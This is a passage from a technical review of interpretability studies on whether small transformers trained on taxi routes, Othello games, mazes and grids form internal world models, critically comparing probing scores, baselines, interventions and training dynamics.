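| Measurement | Reached halfway between steps |
|---|---|
| Goal compass | 200 and 700 |
| Complete legal-move sets | 700 and 1,500 |
| Current position, average accuracy | 700 and 1,500 |
| Current position, 50% threshold | 1,500 and 3,000 |
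| Teleportation | 1,500 and 3,000 |
| Street probing | 3,000 and 5,000 |
| Current position, 90% threshold | 5,000 and 10,000 |
| Stress test | 1,500 and 10,000 |
| Detour test | 10,000 and 45,000 |

The compass develops before localisation however we measure position, but the evidence that legal moves do too is weaker. Measured by average accuracy, localisation reaches its halfway point in the same interval as the legal-move score, and the checkpoints are too far apart to show which got there first. Legal moves are still ahead at step 1,500, when they have reached 88 per cent of their final score and average position accuracy has reached 51 per cent, but this lead is much smaller than the contrast between 86.8 and 8.8 per cent suggests. The data give good support to the claim that navigation matures before *reliable* localisation. They do not show that the network had learned nearly all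 the legal moves before it had learned much about its position.

The choice of layers may also affect the dates. Beckmann and colleagues measured each indicator at one fixed layer chosen from the finished model: layer 40 for decoding, 33 for teleportation, 43 for the compass and 44 for legal moves. If the early network represented position most clearly at another layer, the decoding score would make localisation appear to emerge later than it did. The adding experiment relied more on hindsight, because the researchers took the frequencies themselves from the finished network, but fixing the layers this way could still distort the comparison.

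Teleportation may be the indicator most affected. Between steps 5,000 and 10,000, its score fell from 57.9 to 53.1 per cent, while the decoding score rose from 40.4 to 71.1. After step 45,000, decoding was almost perfect, but teleportation kept improving, from 66.7 to 88.1 per cent. Perhaps the network first learned to represent the taxi's position and only later used that representation consistently, or perhaps it had used the position all along and the layer where an edit works best changed during training. Searching for the best layer again at every checkpoint would help distinguish these explanations.

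The early teleportation scores also need a baseline for comparison. Without any edit, the model chose the "teleported" move in 13.6 per cent of scenes at step 50, presumably because it was close to guessing. This rate fell to 0.4 per cent by step 10,000 and to zero by step 30,000, so the later scores are better evidence that the edit itself changes the move.

All these dates come from one training run with one random seed. Nanda and colleagues found that phases occurred in the same order across five seeds but at different dates. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of language-model training runs by van der Wal and colleagues (2025), in which capabilities generally emerged at similar stages but some runs differed substantially. The order in the taxi model is therefore more likely to recur than the step numbers, though another run could change either. Researchers could test this retrospective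 finding as a prediction by fixing the layers and thresholds from this run and checking whether the order recurs in models with new seeds.

### What the routes can and cannot date

Beckmann and colleagues measured behaviour at only seven of the twelve checkpoints, with none between steps 1,500 and 10,000. In that interval, the decoding score rose from 8.8 to 71.1 per cent, and the share of stress-test rides that were legal rose from 3.3 to 48.5 per cent. The routes may have improved steadily or all at once, before or after the position code became reliable.

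The stress test can also make gradual improvement look sudden, because a single illegal move fails a ride. Suppose every ride has 60 moves, each with the same independent chance of being legal. If 94.5 per cent of moves are legal, about 3 per cent of rides succeed. At 98.8 per cent, about 48 per cent succeed, and at 99.9 per cent, about 94 per cent do. Real rides vary in length and their errors are not independent, but the calculation shows that small improvements in individual moves could produce most of the rise in the stress test's success rate.

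This matters for the claim that internal measures change before behaviour does. At step 1,500, the network may already have been making legal moves most of the time, in which case the high legal-move score reflected its current behaviour, not its later behaviour. In the adding experiment, the internal measures changed while the loss on new examples stayed flat. To show the same for the taxi model, researchers would need to compare its indicators with a continuous measure of behaviour, such as next-move loss, at every checkpoint.

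The same issue arises in the debate about sudden abilities in language models. Barez and colleagues report that Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that many of these abilities appear suddenly only because of how researchers score them. Barez and colleagues accept this explanation for some cases, but point out that other sharp changes appear in continuous measures and in internal representations. They also describe experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024) in which many attention heads improved gradually but together produced a sharp change. A sudden improvement in the taxi model's routes would therefore not imply that any single representation had formed suddenly.

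Beckmann and colleagues recommend the decoding score as an indicator partly because it closely tracks performance on the stress and detour tests during training. But any two abilities that improve throughout training will appear to track each other. Both kinds of score also penalise occasional errors heavily, which makes them agree more closely. With a 50 per cent threshold, the decoding score would have risen much earlier and matched the test scores less well.

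The decoding score is a poor measure of progress late in training. From step 45,000 to the end, it rose only from 97.6 to 99.6 per cent, while the share of stress-test rides with an illegal move fell from 13 to 5 per cent and success on the detour test rose from 59.5 to 77.0 per cent. The researchers measure decoding on ordinary rides, and by that stage the network can nearly always represent its position correctly on them. To track later improvement, they could measure the strength of the position signal and the noise on difficult rides at each checkpoint, as they did for the finished large model.

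### Two scores that mislead

Results on the two tests of street knowledge diverged later in training. In the steering test, which uses an artificial prompt, the correct next intersection was among the top five for 59.3 per cent of streets at step 30,000 but 32.2 per cent at step 300,000. Over the same period, the score on the probing test, which uses ordinary rides, rose from 72.4 to 82.6 per cent.

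Between steps 45,000 and 300,000, the steering score fell by 24 points while the share of legal stress-test rides rose by 8. The rise in legal rides is hard to reconcile with the network forgetting the streets, which the steering score alone might suggest. Beckmann and colleagues suspect, but have not confirmed, that the network changed how it uses past positions, so the artificial prompt, which contains only one, became a worse imitation of a real ride. One could test this by checking whether the decline disappears when the prompts contain several past positions.

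They prefer the probing test partly because its score rises as training continues. This is somewhat circular, since an indicator chosen because it improves steadily cannot be independent evidence of steady improvement. The behavioural results and the known weakness of the artificial prompt are better reasons for the choice.

Early in training, a poor position code also lowers the probing score, as it did in the shortest-path models. At step 1,500, probes of the same design identified the current intersection 43.6 per cent of the time and the next one 20.5 per cent. By step 10,000, these figures had risen to 90.4 and 59.4 per cent, so some of the early rise in the street score must come from better localisation. After step 30,000, accuracy rose by less than 2 points for the current intersection but by 10 for the next one. Better localisation can explain little of that later gain, which is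 therefore better evidence that the network's representation of the streets themselves was improving.

The compression score, which tests whether the model accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same place, is misleading early in training. It was 0.404 at step 200, when only 1.8 per cent of stress-test rides stayed legal. It fell to 0.025 at step 700 and zero at step 1,500, then rose to 0.329 at step 45,000 and 0.484 at the end. The nearly untrained model at step 200 therefore scores higher than the fairly competent one at step 45,000.

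A model can get a high compression score by failing to distinguish between routes. A network that gives every move the same probability regardless of where the taxi has been accepts the same continuations after any two routes, so its compression score is perfect. The model at step 200 was probably close to this, since the researchers could read the taxi's position from it only 3 per cent of the time. As training went on, its predictions began to depend on the route, but unreliably, so they differed even between routes that ended at the same intersection. The score fell, and it recovered only as the model became more accurate. Vafa and colleagues paired compression with a distinction test, which guards against this error because a network with the same predictions everywhere cannot tell any two states apart.

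## Reading the Othello board inside a move predictor

Othello-GPT learned from game records that list the squares where players put their discs, but not the resulting board. A network that tracks the board has to infer it from the moves, as the taxi model has to infer its position from a list of turns. Experiments on Othello-GPT also show how much a probe's score depends on which variable researchers look for and which baseline they compare the score with.

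In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, starting with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the player who placed it may not own it now.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty, and it received neither the rules nor the layout of the board. On new games, its highest-scoring move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this result, because the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed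 every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

### Probing and editing 64 squares

The researchers trained a separate probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. The best error rate for linear probes was 20.4 per cent, not far below the 26.7 per cent they reached on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small two-layer networks, did much better. When applied to the network's seventh layer, they had an error rate of 1.7 per cent on the trained network and 26.2 per cent on the untrained one.

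The untrained network is an important control because a nonlinear probe can do some computation of its own. If the probe were working out the board from traces of the moves, it should have had some success on the untrained network too. This control isn't perfect, since training might make the record of moves easier for the probe to use without the network computing the board.

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time. They adjusted the activation *x* in small steps,

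*x′* = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where *L* is the probe's penalty for not reading the desired board and *α* is the step size. They made this edit at the latest move, in the fourth layer and every layer after it. Editing one layer was not enough. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc after the first edit, but later layers stopped restoring it as the edits continued.

For an edited board with *N* legal moves, the researchers took the network's *N* highest-scoring moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Across 1,000 cases, the average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked at least as well on boards that no legal game could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can therefore choose legal moves for board positions that never occurred in its training games.

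### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents who owns each disc relative to the player whose turn it is. A black disc counts as "mine" when black is to move and "theirs" when white is. Linear probes for mine, theirs and empty reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, while linear probes for black, white and empty on the same network reached at most 75.0 per cent. This is a simpler explanation for the earlier linear probes' failure, which had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated format.

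Algebra shows why the choice matters. Let *s* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when *s* × *t* = +1. A linear probe that receives *s* and *t* can compute only *as* + *bt* + *c*. To identify the disc's colour, this sum would have to be positive in both black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative in both white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Adding the two black cases gives 2*c* > 0, but adding the two white cases gives 2*c* < 0, so no such probe exists. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which explains why it succeeded.

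The relative format also suits the task because a move is legal if it traps "theirs" between "mine", whichever colour is to move, so the network can use the same calculations for both players. Some attention heads fit this format, attending only to the current player's past moves or only to the opponent's.

The new directions also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "theirs" or "empty" direction at each layer, without the repeated adjustments that the earlier nonlinear method needed. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the nonlinear method. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear method and 2.73 with no edit.

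A low probe score can mean that the researcher looked for the wrong variable. Someone who saw only the linear probes' scores for black and white discs might have concluded that training taught the network almost nothing about the board.

After the first attention layer, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy, because attention heads there spread information about which squares players have used. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that a linear probe for the relative board succeeded even on a single-layer transformer. Success at such shallow depth raises the question of how much of the board someone could predict without following the flips.

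### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, answers that question by placing each probe score between two reference points. The floor *F* is the best score obtainable from a chosen set of simple facts about the input. The ceiling *C* is the best score obtainable from the whole input. The difference, *C* − *F*, is the headroom. If the probe scores *S*, the share of the headroom it recovers is

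*U* = (*S* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*).

A probe at the floor gets a rescaled score of 0, even if its raw score is high, and a probe at the ceiling gets 1. In Othello the ceiling is a raw score of 1, because the moves completely determine the board.

Garg computed three floors, each using more information than the last. The first uses only the move number and the location of the square. The second adds whether a player used the square in the last four moves, which player did, and how far the square is from the latest move. The third adds who placed a disc there and how long ago. It therefore describes the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. New probes on the original Othello-GPT gave these results:

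| Information used by the floor | Floor accuracy | Headroom recovered: black/white, linear | Headroom recovered: black/white, nonlinear | Headroom recovered: mine/theirs, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and location | 62% | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Also recent moves | 66% | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Also disc placement, without flips | 80–81% | −30% | 45% | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white discs was 74 per cent accurate, worse than a baseline that records who placed each disc and ignores flips, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe that labelled discs "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player to move, was 99 per cent accurate and closed 92 per cent of the gap between the strictest baseline and perfect accuracy. The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board is therefore strongest for the relative encoding.

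The nonlinear probe's 45 per cent probably understates what the network represents. Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and treats their scores as lower bounds. The original nonlinear probes were 98.3 per cent accurate, which would be about 91 per cent of the headroom above the 80 per cent floor, although the comparison is rough because the test positions differ. The relative encoding's main advantage is that a much simpler probe can read it.

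Even the strictest baseline has an inflated score, because nearly half the squares in an average position are empty and disc placement identifies all of them. On occupied squares, disc placement predicted the owner correctly only about 65 per cent of the time. Scoring only occupied squares would test more directly whether the network tracks which discs have been flipped.

These floors are also more informative than probing an untrained network. Li and colleagues reached 71 to 75 per cent accuracy on their untrained network, and Nanda and colleagues report at most 37 per cent on theirs. The 37 per cent baseline is almost certainly too low, because always answering "empty" would be right about 46 per cent of the time. Subtracting it from the trained network's score would greatly exaggerate what training added.

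A floor still depends on the information the researcher uses to calculate it. Including rough guesses about which discs had flipped would raise the floor and lower the probe's share of the headroom.

Outside Othello, the ceiling can matter as much as the floor. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, then tested them on data where the right way to weight the studies was harder to infer. The probe's R² for a quantity used in the weighting fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of the headroom rose slightly, from 78 to 82 per cent. The network still represented about the same share of the available information, so the lower R² reflects a drop in that information rather than damage to the representation.

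The same method weakens some published claims about language models. Researchers had probed two sizes of Llama 2, a model from Meta, for the locations of places in New York City, and reported R² values of 0.22 and 0.36. Predicting location from the spelling of the names alone gives 0.33, probably because many names contain a borough or a number, so these scores cannot show that the models have a map of the city. For places around the world, spelling gives 0.61 and the larger model's probe gives 0.91, which is much better evidence of a map.

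### Comparing seven model families

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) raise other objections to probing in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. A probe may rely on accidental correlations. It also does not show how the network organises its information as a whole, so it can miss spatial relations between squares, which a model of the board ought to capture.

After training on the full set of random Othello games, seven kinds of language model (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) each predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Earlier training on ordinary language gave no consistent advantage and often made the models worse at Othello. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent.

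To compare the models' internal representations, the researchers gave two models the same games and collected their final-layer activations, *F₁* and *F₂*. They then looked for a linear map *W* that minimises

‖*WF₁* − *F₂*‖,

the distance between the converted activations of the first model and the activations of the second. In another version, the algorithm did not know which activations came from the same position. It learned the map by trying to make the converted activations indistinguishable from those of the second model. On random games, the cosine similarity after conversion ranged from 74 to 93 per cent with matched positions and from 73 to 97 per cent without.

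The design does not support Yuan and Søgaard's view that this is stronger evidence for a board model than the earlier probes. The models they aligned had trained on only 20,000 games each and still predicted illegal moves in 27 to 38 per cent of random-game positions, so what they had in common is very unlikely to have been an accurate board. Final-layer activations are also close to the output, so two models with similar predictions may have similar activations there even if they track the board differently.

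High similarity also may not mean that the map pairs the right positions. For BART and Mistral, similarity was 79 per cent when the algorithm was given the matching positions and 97 per cent when it was not, but withholding that information should not make the right correspondence easier to find. A better test would align fully trained models at a middle layer and use untrained models as a baseline.

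### Why the network represents squares it does not yet need

Many discs have no effect on which moves are legal next. Othello-GPT represents most of these discs, even though it is trained only to predict the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traced these representations to different parts of the training signal.

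During training, prediction errors can shape the representation at a given move in three ways. In *direct learning*, the representation improves because it helps predict the next move. In *pre-caching*, it improves because later positions read it through attention and use it to predict their own next moves. In *circuit sharing*, the network uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation learned because it helps at one position also runs at others, where it may have no immediate use.

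The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on about five million random games and fitted linear probes to the finished network. Then they repeated the training run exactly, with the same starting weights and order of games. At every update, they measured how much each part of the signal moved the network's representation of a square towards its final form, and added up the effects over the run. A square counted as useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves. The table shows 95 per cent confidence intervals, and positive numbers indicate movement towards the final form.

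| Training signal | Useful squares | Squares with no effect on the next move |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning made a clear contribution only to the useful squares. The network learned the other squares mainly through circuit sharing, and also through pre-caching. Linear probes were also more accurate on useful squares than on the others at every layer, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

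This helps explain the inductive bias probe's finding that Othello networks tended to treat different boards with the same legal moves alike. The squares that distinguish such boards often have no effect on the next move, so training does less to make the network represent them well. Affordance packing in the taxi model may have a similar origin. Reporting accuracy separately for squares that do and don't affect the next move would show the difference between them, which an overall accuracy hides. The result comes from one training run and covers only the 16 central squares at every fourth move.

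*Myopic training* can test pre-caching more directly. It prevents prediction errors at later positions from affecting what the network computes at earlier ones. A myopic network can still use information from earlier positions, but its training does not reward it for preparing information there. Rofin and colleagues found that myopic transformers could not learn a toy task that required one attention layer to prepare information for the next. On children's stories, a myopic language model had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for an ordinary one, although probes could read parts of speech about equally well in both. For Othello, it would be informative to compare how well myopic and ordinary networks represent the squares with no immediate effect. The attribution results suggest that a myopic network would still represent many of them through circuit sharing.

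The totals in the table show which signals produced the board representation but not when it formed. Yuan and Søgaard trained separate models on different numbers of random games, which gives a rough learning curve for behaviour. GPT-2 without language training chose illegal moves 49.2 per cent of the time after 2,000 games, 26.8 per cent after 20,000, 13.6 per cent after 200,000, 10.4 per cent after two million and less than 0.1 per cent after the full set. Probing each of these models for the board state would show whether the board representation improved at the same time as the large final drop in illegal moves or before it.

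### One board or many local rules

Lin and colleagues (2024) argued for a rival account in the post *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*. On this account, Othello-GPT uses many local rules, each covering a few squares, rather than one unified model of the game. One neuron they found responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it then marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This rule is a shortcut because it does not check who owns the discs, which affects whether they flip.

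In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

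To check that these neurons do what the trees describe, Singh and colleagues picked two patterns that would make the same square legal, such as a line along a diagonal and a line along a row. They switched off the neurons associated with one pattern and measured how often the square's probability fell below a tenth of its original value. For the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block, the probability fell this far in 34.4 per cent of cases when the square was legal through the pattern whose neurons were off, and in 7.9 per cent when it was legal through the other pattern. The neurons are fairly specific, but in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability without them, so other mechanisms must contribute.

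Rule-like neurons in the later layers are consistent with a board representation. The trees take the state of the board as their input, and trees that used the network's own board representation worked about as well. Othello's legality rule is a list of local patterns, since a move is legal if any of eight directions contains a suitable line. A network that represented the board perfectly and applied the rule correctly could well contain such neurons.

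The early layers, which compute the board state, are a better place to look for evidence of unreliable shortcuts, such as the neuron for A4. But Singh and colleagues cite Maar (2025), who identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not fit short local rules. The network may combine a general method for updating the board with shortcuts for common cases.

Late in the game, the network also seems able to choose moves without using the full board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where a probe could read all 64 squares with the first layer where the logit lens showed the correct legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer. By then, most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be legal, so a simple rule may often be enough. But editing the network's board representation in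 late positions still changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network continues to use that representation too.

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied how well Othello-GPT follows the rules. They distinguished illegal moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. The total probability the network gave to illegal moves stayed low but grew during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. This is a stricter measure than the 0.01 per cent error rate, which counts only the network's top choice.

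They also tested whether rule violations can be detected from the activations. Linear probes at layer 5 accurately separated legal from illegal moves, and distinguished the three kinds of violation. A simpler detector uses the distance between the activations at successive moves and needs no labelled examples. It scored a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen legal move about 68 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. For moves onto occupied squares, the figure was only about 60 per cent, even though occupied squares are among the easiest facts to read from the network. A detector's weak performance is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the information needed to recognise a violation.

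Cao and colleagues conclude that the network largely follows the rules of Othello, but a large enough set of local rules could produce the same behaviour, so this doesn't decide between the two accounts. Nor do the tests with missing openings and impossible boards. They rule out memorised games and boards, but a rule about three squares works equally well on a board the network has never seen.

The training games seem to affect how reliably the network tracks the board. Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 140,000 championship games. Its top move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time. The best nonlinear probe misread 9.4 per cent of squares, compared with 1.7 per cent for the version trained on random games. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that the championship version gave different predictions for the same board after different openings, and that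 replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. The shortest-path and random-walk taxi models differ in a similar way, but the championship set is also more than a hundred times smaller than the random set, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the kind of game.

Rare patterns would better distinguish the two accounts. A network that applies the general rule should handle a line of six trapped discs about as well as a line of two, provided it represents the board correctly. One that relies on separate local rules should make more mistakes on patterns that were rare in training, even when a probe shows that it represents every square in the line correctly.

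## Maps in models trained on mazes and grids

A network can store Othello's rules or Manhattan's streets in its weights during training because they never change, but a network that solves mazes gets a new map in every prompt and has to assemble it before using it. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained small transformers on mazes written as text. Each prompt lists the maze's connections in random order, as pairs of neighbouring cells, and then gives a start and a target. A wall separates any two neighbouring cells whose pair is not listed. The model has to write out the shortest path, cell by cell.

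### Reading a whole maze from one activation

The researchers' best model, nicknamed jirpy, has 12 layers and 9.6 million weights. On new six-by-six mazes without loops, 99.2 per cent of its paths ended at the target, but only 84.0 per cent respected the walls and 82.4 per cent were exactly right. In at least 15 per cent of mazes, therefore, it reached the target by going through a wall. Ending at the target is easy because the prompt names the target and the model only has to write that name at some point. The hardest prediction was the first step away from the start, which jirpy got right 86.7 per cent of the time.

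Ivanitskiy and colleagues looked for a map in the activation at the marker that ends the prompt, when the model has read the whole maze but written none of the path. For each cell, they trained four linear probes on this activation, one for each side, to predict whether there is a wall. Accuracy peaked at layer 2 and declined in later layers. Five of the models they trained solved mazes well and had probe accuracies above 90 per cent. The best layer was layer 2 in four of them and layer 3 in the fifth. In models that solved mazes poorly, probe accuracy never exceeded 80 per cent.

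These scores have a high baseline. A six-by-six maze has 144 cell sides, of which 24 are on the outer edge and always walled. If the maze has no loops and every cell is reachable, 70 of the remaining 120 sides are open. Always answering "wall" at the edge and "open" elsewhere would therefore score 65 per cent. Counting how often each cell appears in the list would score higher. Each cell appears once for every connection it has, so a corner cell that appears twice must be open on both of its inner sides. A network could collect these counts without tracking which cells the list pairs together. Probes trained on the counts alone would show how much of the 90 per cent requires a map.

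Some models solved mazes well even though probes could not read a map from their activations, so a low probe score doesn't show that a model lacks information about the walls. Hallway is a smaller model with six layers and 1.2 million weights, trained only on mazes without forks. One of its attention heads attends mostly to cells one step away along an open passage and ignores neighbours behind a wall. A model with such a head can look up each next cell in the prompt, so it may solve the maze without ever gathering all of it into one activation.

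Ivanitskiy and colleagues also trained probes on checkpoints of both models. In jirpy, probe accuracy and maze solving improved fastest during the same periods. Hallway never developed a clear linear map. A poster on the same work, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, concludes that maps do not form in models that only need to follow paths. That is plausible, but the models differ in more than their mazes. Jirpy is eight times as large, was trained for six passes through its data instead of one, and was trained to predict only the path, while hallway also had to predict the randomly ordered list of connections.

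In jirpy, the internal score and performance rose together, unlike in the network that learned addition, so the probe did not reveal the improvement in advance. The timing also does not show that the map caused the improvement, and the researchers call their evidence "suggestive but incomplete".

### Finding the connections in two ways

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) ran the missing interventions in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They studied two models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, each with six layers and about 19 million weights, which solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes respectively. The models differ mainly in how they encode token order. Stan uses a separate learned vector for every position in the prompt, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are.

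In these prompts a semicolon follows every connection. The researchers noticed that some attention heads in the first layer (three of Stan's eight and all four of Terry's) look back from each semicolon to the tokens one and three places earlier, which name the two connected cells. The heads copy a transformed version of each cell's vector to the semicolon. From the weights, one can work out what they should write there for any connection:

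Σ *a_{h,c}* *W_h* *t_c*,

where *t_c* is the vector for cell *c*, *W_h* is the matrix that head *h* applies to it, *a_{h,c}* is the attention the head pays to that cell, and the sum runs over the heads and the two cells. Stan's heads divide the grid like a chessboard, with one head handling cells of one colour and two heads handling the other. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so this arrangement usually sends the two cells of a connection through different heads.

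Spies and colleagues then searched for the same features without using the heads. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-describes each activation with four times as many numbers, nearly all of them zero. The aim is to give each feature that overlaps with others in superposition its own number. To find which numbers matter, the researchers fitted a decision tree for every possible connection, which predicts from these numbers whether that connection was the one just listed. Terry represents each connection with one feature, while Stan uses two: a general feature that is active for every connection and a feature specific to that connection.

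The two searches agree well for Stan. The directions computed from the heads closely matched those from the autoencoder after the researchers subtracted 0.6 times the general feature, a weight they chose to give the best match. In a second check, which did not need that adjustment, they replaced each head's output with its average from mazes without the connection. The autoencoder's feature for that connection responded, with the same division of the grid among the heads. In Terry the features also responded, but it was hard to tell what each head did.

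Stan's pair of features may also explain why earlier attempts to edit mazes along a probe's direction failed. A probe finds a single direction, and according to Spies and colleagues, moving along it would disturb both the general feature and the specific one.

### Adding and removing a passage

To add a passage to the model's map, the researchers worked on the activations after the first layer and set the connection's feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had observed. They had to use every semicolon because a connection missing from the list has no semicolon of its own. To remove a passage, they set its feature to zero. They then converted the features back into activations and let the model write its path. An edit succeeded if the path was correct for the altered maze. They tested 200 examples per connection. Passing activations through the autoencoder without an edit did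 not change the models' behaviour.

Adding connections worked more often than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection exists than on signs that it doesn't. The evidence for this comes mostly from Terry, because Stan cannot handle prompts longer than those it trained on, and the removal tests used prompts with one extra connection, the one to be removed.

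The asymmetry in Terry has other possible explanations. After a removal, the prompt still names both cells, so later layers can read those tokens again and restore the connection, much as a later layer of Othello-GPT restored an edited disc. The two edits also start from different mazes, an ordinary one for additions and one that already has an extra passage for removals. Repeating the removal at several layers, or also editing the activations at the two cells' names, would show whether the model recovers the connection from the prompt.

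Stan fails when the prompt lists an extra connection, but surprisingly, switching on the feature for an extra connection produced the right path in 35 per cent of cases. Its later layers can therefore use a map with more connections than its first layer can encode from the prompt. As with the taxi model, the failure on unfamiliar inputs comes from outside the map.

The edits are good evidence that the model uses the connection features. They are weaker evidence that it *learned* a map in the sense Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed, since a simple decoder could identify a connection from the three tokens before the semicolon. The probes at the end of the prompt are better evidence of this, because the model has to gather information from the whole list in one place. Nobody has edited that assembled map. It would be easy to check whether switching on a connection at the semicolons also changes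 the probes' output at the end of the prompt.

### Exploring a grid or crossing it by the shortest path

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues trained two goal-directed models to compare with their exploring model, which groups cells by their legal moves in its last layers. All three models use GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 124 million weights, and work on open four-by-four grids. The prompt alternates cell names with compass directions. Every sequence gives the 16 cells new random names, so these models too have to build their map from the prompt.

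| | Exploring | Shortest-path | Shortest-path, then random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk in the prompt | Random, up to 120 steps | Visits each cell once | Random, 10 to 50 steps |
| What it learned to predict | Every next step | Only the shortest path | Only the shortest path |
| Accuracy on its own task | Over 96% after 30 steps | 100% | Over 97% |
| Five-by-five grid, any legal step | 98.3% | – | – |
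| Five-by-five grid, path between opposite edges | – | 3.6% | 78% |
| Five-by-five grid, all paths | – | – | 42.2% |
| Needs past directions | Until about layer 8 | At every layer | At every layer |

The shortest-path model is brittle. It scored zero whenever the walk in the prompt differed in length from those in training. Further training on random walks helped a great deal, but the model still solved only 28.6 per cent of paths too long for a four-by-four grid.

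The exploring model's task is easier, so these scores do not show that it generalises better. It has to produce only one legal step, and several are usually available, while the other models have to produce a complete shortest path. A model that chose each step of a four-step path correctly 81 per cent of the time would complete about 43 per cent of such paths.

As walks got longer, the exploring model's accuracy fell from 100 per cent after two or three steps to 71 per cent at around 11, then recovered after 30. In short walks the model favours going back the way it came, but this preference fades in longer ones. Going back is legal at any length, so a model that always did this would have stayed at 100 per cent. Baumgartner and colleagues think the dip occurs as the model switches from this habit to using a map that is not yet reliable.

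The main evidence for a map is a linear probe that predicts a cell's coordinates. Its R² rises from 0.15 at layer 1 to 0.93 at layer 8, and the directions for the two coordinates are almost perpendicular. The analysis of the goal-directed models instead relies on principal component analysis, which plots activations along the few directions in which they vary most. In the shortest-path model, cells that mirror each other across the grid's horizontal midline nearly coincide on this plot. But the model solves its task perfectly, so it must distinguish those cells somewhere, probably along directions the plot leaves out. Coordinate probes on all three models would be a fairer comparison.

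### Removing the directions

Baumgartner and colleagues found a clearer contrast with a causal test. They set the activations at all past direction tokens to zero at the input to one layer, leaving those at the cell names and the latest direction unchanged. If the model has already used the directions to work out where the cells are, this should not hurt its performance.

They tested the exploring model on walks that form a loop, such as north, west, south and east, where it must name the starting cell. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they removed the directions in the early layers and 100 per cent when they removed them only from layer 8 onwards. The "sharp phase transition" they report at layer 8 is a change between layers, not during training. For a step out and back, accuracy recovered fully by layer 2, probably because some heads in layer 1 attend directly to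 the previous cell. In the goal-directed models, accuracy recovered only gradually across the layers and still depended on the directions in the last layer.

The exploring model's recovery is convincing because it succeeds despite a crude edit. The other models' failures are harder to interpret. These activations are not normally zero, so setting them to zero may do damage beyond removing the directions. The researchers also tested those models on shortest paths instead of loops. They could remove both doubts by replacing the activations with averages, as Beckmann and colleagues did in the taxi model, and giving all three models the same task.

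Another experiment shows how the exploring model takes a step. The researchers copied the output of layer 1's attention at a direction token from one walk into another. In 97.4 per cent of trials, the model named the cell in the copied direction from its current cell in the second walk. In 2.2 per cent, it named the cell from the first walk. The attention output at this layer therefore mostly encodes a direction of travel that later layers can apply to any cell.

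### Which measurements would transfer

The maze and grid studies rely on three signs of a map, and each depends on how the task presents space.

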